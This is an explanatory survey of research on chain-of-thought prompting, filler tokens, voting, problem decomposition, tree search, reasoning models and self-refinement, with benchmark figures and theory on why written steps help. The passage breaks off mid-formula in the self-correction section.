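Five cups start in the order A, B, C, D, E. Someone swaps the first two, moves the last cup to the front, and then swaps the second and fourth. Writing down the order after each shuffle gives BACDE, EBACD and finally ECABD. Each line requires only the previous line and one shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles are no harder per line than three. Answering at once requires accounting for all the shuffles together, because the effect of a late shuffle depends on everything that came before it.

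*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem of deciding whether a list of shuffles returns all five cups to their starting places. It proves that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately and be right for lists of every length, even if its width grows as a power of the length and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. If a transformer first writes out a number of steps proportional to the length, it can solve the problem with far less width and a fixed precision.

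The negative half of the theorem depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that TC⁰ does not contain all of the class NC¹. The positive half shows that suitable weights exist for each length, but not that training will find them.

The theorem also allows a large model to do well on short lists. A model could combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes only seven rounds for 128 shuffles, so dozens of layers might be enough. The difficulty comes when the list is too long for the number of layers in the model.

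Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the shuffling problem in three ways. Models trained to give only the answer were mostly around 20% accurate, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions, while those trained to write each intermediate arrangement solved the task well. Training on intermediate arrangements also gives a model more information about the problem, which might have explained the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore trained a third set to predict those arrangements without reading their own predictions back in. These models could not solve the task well either, so the benefit came from feeding the steps back into the model.

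### Theorems from 2026

Recent work relies less on conjectures. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that allowing more steps always makes new problems solvable, if the number of steps is at least proportional to the input length, n. Even an increase from n steps to n^1.01 is enough. They first used the fact that transformers and conventional computers can simulate each other with a limited increase in running time. This gave a weaker result, which required raising the number of steps to its ninth power. They refined it with padding, which adds meaningless symbols to the input so that a result about long inputs also applies to shorter ones. The theorem shows that some problems require the extra steps, but it doesn't identify a useful one.

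Removing the conjecture can also make a result too weak to apply to real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an unconditional limit on transformers that apply a series of functions without writing intermediate steps. The limit holds when the product of the number of attention heads, their dimension and their numerical precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the prompt length in tokens and L is the number of layers. For a two-layer model and a prompt of a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06. The product is at least in the thousands in any real language model, so the limit concerns what happens as inputs grow without bound.

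In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have less of it than models that use all of them.

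### Do the steps have to make sense?

Li and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2022) in which worked examples helped even though their reasoning was incorrect. As with Min and colleagues' random labels, flawed examples may still show the model what to do, in this case to write out some working. The model then writes its own steps, which can be better than those in the examples. So although the finding seems to suggest that the content of steps is unimportant, it is compatible with the view that a model's own steps need to contain useful results.

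Filler tokens more directly test whether extra tokens help only by giving the model more time. If so, a row of dots should work as well as written reasoning. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote dots instead of steps did no better than one that answered directly. Pfau and colleagues, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), found that transformers trained with filler could solve hard algorithmic problems that they could not solve when answering directly. But when the training data mixed filler with step-by-step sequences, filler did not raise accuracy above the baseline on the longer problems.

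Filler also makes some newer general-purpose models more accurate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, while counting to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler also raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letters. It helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This makes sense because a transformer reads from left to right, so it cannot use dots that come before the question to work on it.

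These gains are consistent with the serial-computation account. Dots give the model more positions where it can calculate in parallel, so they can help with questions that need only a few steps in sequence. But a dot doesn't carry a result from one pass to the next, so adding more dots doesn't lengthen the sequence of operations.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach. If a model's finished chain of reasoning is replaced with filler or a copy of the question, its accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, however the model was trained. They tested this with a version of the shuffling problem that has 60 possible answers. Small transformers that could write their steps solved it at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the steps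 before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, about 1.7%. Models trained to answer without steps could handle short lists but failed on long ones, and those with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of downloadable reasoning models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens of the reasoning did as much harm as erasing it, but shuffling whole sentences did none. This is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because nobody knows the ceiling for these benchmarks. A finished chain also often states the answer, which a model can copy even when the sentences are shuffled. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The results do show that the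 models worked out their answers in the text and could not simply do so again in a single pass.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) treats useful content and extra computation as competing explanations for why written steps help, and favors content over length. However, the two are hard to separate for long serial problems, because the model can do the extra computation only if each step records something that the next step needs.

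### Why surface form matters

Neither account explains why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different results. Part of the reason is that a model processes text as tokens, and a capital letter, a space or a line break can change how software splits a phrase into them. Prompts that look almost identical to a person may therefore reach the model as different token sequences.

Some words and phrasings also appear far more often than others in a model's training data. Min and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that models did better on few-shot tasks when the terms involved were common in that data. A similar effect might apply to instructions, because the training data contains many translations that follow a common way of asking for one, and few or none that follow an unusual request with the same meaning.

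Perplexity is one measure of how familiar a prompt is to a model. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict.

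Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity tended to perform better across a wide range of tasks. They started with a few handwritten prompts for each task and generated more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into another language and back. The prompts with the lowest perplexity were consistently effective, which suggests a way to choose between wordings without labelled answers. The finding also fits the inference account, in which unnatural text in a prompt makes the task harder to identify.

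The finding applies only to reasonable prompts for the same task. "The cat sat on the mat" has low perplexity but won't help a shop sort returns. Perplexity is also an average over the whole text, so a prompt may score well because of predictable phrases unrelated to the instruction. The link is a correlation in models from 2022 or earlier. Developers have since trained models extensively on instructions in many different wordings, which may have weakened the link.

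### What theory predicts about a prompt

The serial-computation account predicts that written steps should help most when each stage depends on the last and the number of stages grows with the input, as in tracking a series of changes, following links through a network or solving a system of equations. They should help least with recalling a fact or judging the tone of a review. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* also predicts that steps may lower accuracy on tasks that need little serial work, because each additional token is another chance for error. Deciding whether 32 days is more than 30 needs little serial work. An older model might still have made fewer mistakes by writing out the count, although no theorem implies that it needed to.

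Reasoning models write such steps without being asked. The theorems help explain why these models are good at mathematics, but they give no reason to expect that adding "think step by step" to the prompt will improve the output further. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Theory is much less helpful in choosing between wordings. Under the theorems, "Show your working" and "let's think step by step" are equivalent if they lead the model to write the same steps. The inference formula does depend on wording, but nobody can calculate the weights without access to the model, and they reflect training text that most companies keep private. If the account is right, clearer wording should bring diminishing returns, and rewording an already clear prompt should make very little difference. In the Marie Curie example, the weight on the right task is already 0.99 after two examples,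 and complete certainty would raise the probability of "Polish" by less than half a percentage point. Large swings between clear prompts, which later experiments looked for, would mean that wording affects more than the model's identification of the task.

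## Experiments on asking the model to reason step by step

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out steps before its answer, more than tripled one model's score on school mathematics problems with no further training. Later experiments found that the gains come mostly from mathematics and similar tasks, and that reasoning models gain little from being told to reason step by step because they already do so.

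### Worked examples and model size

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved word problems followed by a new one. The baseline prompt showed only the answer to each solved problem, while the chain-of-thought prompt included a few sentences of working before each answer.

In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

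The main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Size made a great difference, as these accuracy figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM show. (A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

| Model and number of parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
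| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model trained to check its solutions. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Writing out steps also did not help with easy problems that needed a single operation, where the largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% and the largest PaLM stayed at 94.1%.

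Worked examples contain more information than bare answers, so Wei and colleagues tested whether that information alone explained the gain. With LaMDA, another Google model, examples that showed the working before the answer raised accuracy on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy was 6.1% when the same explanations came after the answer, because the model could no longer use its own steps to reach it. Accuracy was 6.4% when the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. The benefit evidently came from writing useful steps before the answer, as the serial-computation account predicts.

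Rewording the examples changed the size of the gain but didn't eliminate it. Three of the researchers each wrote worked solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with them. With a deliberately terse version it scored 11.1%, still well above the baseline. Wording mattered more on other tasks. When the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people each flipped it or left it alone, it scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers failed to write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that got it to do the task perfectly.

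Gains in one model also did not always carry over to another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same worked examples raised PaLM's score from 78.1% to 79.9% and lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%.

### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples take effort to write and have to suit the task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Their method first prompts the model with the question and that sentence, and the model writes its reasoning. A second prompt contains the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model responds with a short answer that a program can score.

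When a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions was asked to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Giving it eight worked examples led to higher accuracy, 48.7% and 93.0%. But accuracy on MultiArith was only 27.0% when Kojima and colleagues used irrelevant worked examples from CommonsenseQA.

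They also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Phrase added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

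All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning beat the plain prompt by a wide margin, but the best beat the worst by 33 points. A user who paraphrased the advice in 2022 could count on some gain in arithmetic, though not necessarily one as large as the published gain.

One result from Kojima and colleagues shows how much the gain from step-by-step prompting can depend on the baseline. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. With the answer prompt that Kojima and colleagues normally used, the plain method scored 12.7% and the step-by-step method 54.8%. When they changed the answer prompt to "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, so a gain of 42 points became a loss of two. Since guessing would get about half the questions right, the score of 12.7% probably reflects replies that the marking program could not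 use. On MultiArith, the same change hardly affected the gain (the plain method scored 22.7% and the step-by-step method 79.3%).

Reasoning step by step did not help with commonsense questions, perhaps because the model sometimes reasoned past the right answer. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly chose "child's room" when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it said that a child's room is likely to be in a house and chose "house". In arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept going and changed it to a wrong one. Researchers later found the same fault in reasoning models and named it overthinking.

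### Taking a vote

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model solve each problem many times at a temperature above zero. A program then counted only the final answers and returned the most common one. One problem asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's single most probable chain gave 40 miles, while two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 by different calculations.

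The arithmetic of voting shows when this should work. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, each sample is right with probability 0.6, and the samples are independent. Five votes produce the right answer if at least three are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting makes the model's most likely answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote over five samples is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 41 samples about 90%. If the probability is 0.4, those figures fall to about 32% and 10%.

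These probabilities apply to one question, not to the average over a benchmark. A model that always gets the same six questions in ten right and the other four wrong also has an accuracy of 60%, and voting will not change that. Voting helps most when the model's answers vary but the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. This condition is easier to meet in arithmetic, where mistakes can lead to many different numbers. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win the vote.

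Voting over 40 sampled chains of reasoning per question raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but on CommonsenseQA only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Some of the gain could come from making 40 attempts instead of one, so a fairer test gives the rival method 40 attempts too. Wang and colleagues ran this test with LaMDA by shuffling the order of the examples 40 times and taking a vote. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

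Their claim that voting makes step-by-step reasoning useful even on tasks where it otherwise lowers accuracy is less well supported. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 88.4% with a vote over 40 step-by-step answers. The comparison did not include a vote over direct answers, which might have done as well.

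Forty samples use about 40 times as many output tokens as one, although Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 usually gave most of the benefit. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it would work for ACCEPT or REFUSE but not for the email telling the customer. Answers were more often wrong when the samples disagreed, so the shoe shop could send a three-to-two vote to a member of staff.

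### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

Chain-of-thought prompting often failed on problems longer than the examples. Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed as a remedy, works as follows:

1. Call the model with examples of how to split a problem, and have it list the subproblems for the new one.
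2. Call it again with the first subproblem, and record the answer.
3. Call it with the next subproblem and all the answers so far, and repeat until it answers the original problem.

A problem with k subproblems, counting the original as the last, takes k + 1 calls. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". It first solved "think, machine" and then added the last letter of "learning". For lists of 12 words, which take about 13 calls, accuracy was 74.0%, against 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting with the same two lists as examples. Zhou and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting with more examples, a precaution that many papers on prompting omit, but eight examples raised its accuracy only to 38.4%.

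The headline result came from SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions. On test commands that required longer series than those in the standard training data, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%, and prompting with examples that gave answers without reasoning scored 16.7%. The least-to-most method included eight extra examples showing how to break down these commands, so the researchers had already done much of the difficult reasoning about SCAN's grammar.

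The method hardly helped on GSM8K, whose problems have no standard way to be split. A version that did everything in one call scored 62.4%, against 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems of five or more steps but fell slightly on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed once a person split them up. They also found that examples of splitting do not carry over well between domains, so a user needs new ones for each kind of problem.

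### Searching over partial solutions

With least-to-most prompting, a model that makes a bad early step still has to build on it. In Tree of Thoughts, a program keeps several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. For each puzzle, the program did the following:

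1. Ask the model to propose possible first equations, and note which numbers each would leave.
2. Ask the model three times whether each set of remaining numbers is "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24.
3. Keep the five most promising sets, ask for the next equations from each, and rate the results in the same way.
4. Repeat once more, and return the best complete solution.

This is breadth-first search. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows the most promising path until it fails and then goes back to try another.

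GPT-4 solved 4.0% of 100 hard puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting, 9.0% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. About 60% of the single chains had already gone wrong after the first equation. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4 made 100 chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. The success rate rose to 49%, but using this method in practice would require an external check to identify the correct attempt.

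Tree of Thoughts cost $0.74 per puzzle at 2023 prices, compared with $0.47 for all 100 chains. The search takes 11 calls to propose equations, one at the start and five at each of the next two stages, plus the ratings. If each call proposed eight equations, the search would need 264 ratings. In total, the model wrote about 80 times as many tokens per puzzle as in a single chain.

A simpler version of the method raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Differences this small could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues recommend the method only for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting struggles. It is hardly a prompting technique, because an ordinary program selects what to keep and where to search next. For the Game of 24, a program could find the solutions without a language model by trying every combination.

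### Which tasks benefit

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning (tasks such as sorting words or tracking a coin), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this last gain as a success for chain-of-thought prompting, since a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount of computation.

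They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets and 14 models. They took unusual care over the baseline, checking that the direct prompts produced an early answer and adapting the marking program to each model and dataset so that it rarely failed to find an answer. Again, reasoning step by step brought large gains on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, but little or nothing on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Examples of reasoning worked about as well as a bare instruction to reason. Different wordings of the instruction made little difference, so the sensitivity to wording that Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 had largely gone by 2024.

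On the academic benchmark MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. For questions outside mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when step-by-step reasoning would help.

They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from executing it, such as solving those equations. Written steps mainly improved execution. But models did better when they wrote the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver, a program that works out equations or logical formulas exactly. Written steps therefore helped most on problems that symbolic solvers already handled better.

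This broadly agrees with the theory that reasoning step by step helps with long serial calculations, though it brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a multi-stage task whose questions require linking several facts. The models tested are now old, but the study is still the best evidence of how the instruction affected models that had not been trained to reason at length.

### Tasks on which steps do harm

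Asking a model to reason step by step can lower its accuracy on some tasks even when the average effect is near zero. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model on finding abstract patterns. Step-by-step prompting brought no overall gain, and it lowered every model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of one pattern test.

Step-by-step reasoning has also made a model's social judgements less like people's. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) measured how closely GPT-4's ratings matched people's. Adding "Let's think step by step" often failed to produce any reasoning before the score. When a firmer instruction did produce it, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.15 lower than without reasoning. People presumably give such ratings without working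 through reasons, so reasoning may have moved the model's ratings away from theirs.

Losses like these persist in models with built-in reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, because the model could reconsider an overly literal reading. Extended thinking lowered accuracy on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer.

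*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a person in a story believes or intends. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that length itself contributed to them. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason first and then match the result to an option helped.

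Thinking can also cause errors when a model has access to tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking led a model to do a calculation itself and get it wrong, although it had called a code tool when it was not thinking. In another case, the model decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often thinking causes such failures.

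### Reasoning models and the value of the instruction

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 study from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, tested the instruction to reason step by step on both ordinary and reasoning models. According to Wharton's *Research and Insights*, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

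The greater variability matters because a model's average score can rise even as it makes new errors on questions it used to answer correctly. Someone who uses the model for one kind of question might therefore get worse results despite the higher average. For reasoning models, the drawbacks of asking for step-by-step reasoning are clearer than the benefits.

Most tests from 2026 vary the amount of built-in reasoning rather than the wording of the prompt, but they help explain why asking for more reasoning is unlikely to help. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as the reasoning gets longer and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain.

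One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the model never corrects a mistake, a 20-step chain is free of errors 82% of the time and a 100-step chain only 37%. Too few steps also cause errors, because each step then has to cover too much. A study by Wu and colleagues, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), supports this account. It finds that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because a stronger model can safely do more in one step. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to limits on the model's attention. On either account, "think step by step" helps only a model that would otherwise have stopped too soon.

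Telling a reasoning model to answer directly may not work either. It did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. At high effort, the model thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic gives no figures, but the survey of reasoning models describes similar behaviour in other models, including some that ignored a correct answer they had been given and resumed thinking.

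More reasoning can still improve the output of a current model. Raising Claude Fable 5.2's effort setting from medium to high improved its scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests that Anthropic tracks, but gains above high were uneven.

### Did the technique fail or succeed?

This history could mean that chain-of-thought prompting was a trick for weak models that stopped working as models improved, or that it worked so well that developers built it into training, which made the instruction redundant.

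The evidence favours the second reading for mathematics and other long calculations. In 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested training models on the reasoning that their voting method produced. By 2024, according to Sprague and colleagues, developers were training models heavily on written steps, and systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 used them by default for reasoning problems. Such a model usually writes out steps even when given a plain prompt, so asking for them should make little difference. The steps can still be useful, since reasoning models did far worse at competition mathematics when He and colleagues erased them.

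The first reading is a stronger objection to the broader hopes for the technique. Wei and colleagues suggested that the technique might apply, at least in principle, to any task people can solve through language. But when Sprague and colleagues pooled results, they found almost no benefit outside mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation. The mixed results on common sense and theory of mind suggest that training models to reason has not removed this limit.

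Both readings lead to much the same advice for someone writing a prompt today. "Think step by step" may still be worth testing on a small model, or on one with its reasoning turned off, if the task involves several dependent calculations. Asking for working can also be useful when a person will check it, although Wei and colleagues warn that a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, especially in multiple-choice questions. With a reasoning model, the better experiment is to change the effort setting and compare the results. Where an exact tool exists, it will usually work better than either step-by-step prompting or a reasoning model, as when the shoe shop's software subtracts one date from another.

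## Experiments on asking the model to check and revise its own answer

Self-refinement means having a model criticise its own answer and then revise it. The first experiments reported large gains, but later ones showed that the results depend heavily on the source of the criticism. Revision usually helps when an external check, such as a test suite, exposes the mistakes, but when a model rereads its own reasoning with no new information, revision often fails and sometimes makes the answer worse.

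### Draft, feedback and revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the best-known version of the technique, in which one model does all the work:

1. Give the model the task and have it write a draft.
2. Give it the task and the draft, and ask for feedback that points to a specific fault and suggests a remedy.
3. Give it the task, the earlier drafts and all the feedback so far, and ask for a revision.
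4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or until a set limit (four rounds in their experiments).

In one example, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n. It then wrote feedback that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and it used the formula in its revision.

Madaan and colleagues tried seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now long out of date, and reported an average gain of about 20 points. These are the GPT-4 scores:

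| Task | Direct answer | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Make a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Make code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solve school mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Invent an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |

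The average mixes different kinds of score. In the conversation task, each model's two scores add up to 100, so they are evidently the shares of comparisons that each version won. GPT-4's gain of 49 points therefore means that judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four, which isn't comparable to solving 49 more problems in every hundred. On the three tasks with automatic scoring (faster programs, mathematics and the given concepts), the gain averages about 9 points over the three models, and most of it comes from the concepts task.

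Self-refinement barely improved answers to mathematics problems. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the models could repair some errors that they couldn't find. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 unsuccessful revisions of programs and mathematics solutions. Bad feedback caused 94% of the failures, and in the other 6% the feedback was good but the model revised badly.

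### Learning from failed tests

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave the model feedback beyond its own judgment of its answer. The model attempts a task, an evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. It then tries again with up to three of its most recent notes in the prompt. For programming, the model also writes up to six tests and runs its code against them. The tests may be bad, but running the code still provides information that rereading it would not.

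On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the tests the model wrote for itself. Code that passed all of these tests was wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, where the model often stopped revising too early.

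They also removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% directly and 68% with both tests and written notes. With tests but no notes it solved 60%, and with notes but no tests only 52%. Eight points is just four problems, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Their explanation for the drop to 52% is plausible: without tests, the model couldn't tell when its code was already right, so it kept editing and broke it.

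Shinn and colleagues also reported gains in question answering. With the relevant passages supplied, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Here, however, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key, which a user wouldn't normally have, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong.

### Reasoning with no new information

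In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could correct its own answers without an answer key. They asked the model for an answer, then for a review of that answer, and then for a new answer based on the review. For comparison, they ran a version that used the key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
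|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column helps explain several earlier positive results. If researchers use the answer key to limit revision to wrong answers, the score cannot fall, even if the model can't identify its mistakes. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet tried would fix half the wrong answers in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, higher than it reached by reviewing its answers.

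In one failure, GPT-3.5 was asked for the cost of eating two yogurts a day for 30 days at four for $5, and it correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. That wording implies that there is a problem to find, so Huang and colleagues tried three others with GPT-4-Turbo. None raised accuracy above that of the first answer. It is less certain that revision lowers accuracy, because some of the losses were as small as half a point, or one question in a sample of 200, and the effect varied widely between models. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5 barely changed.

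Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. Huang and colleagues did this for debates between copies of a model. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency, which takes a simple vote among the responses, scored 88.2%. The study did not compare one model reviewing itself with a vote that used the same amount of computation. But a review takes three calls, and a vote over three responses raised the same model's score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

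*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the wider literature and found no major study in which a prompted model corrected itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Some studies used answer keys, and others started from weak drafts. In *Self-Refine*, for example, some first-draft prompts contained unsuitable instructions or examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts were sound.

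Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or when it has been fine-tuned to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples. Prompting alone can be enough if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time.

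### Fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right the first time. When it revises, it fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so the change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

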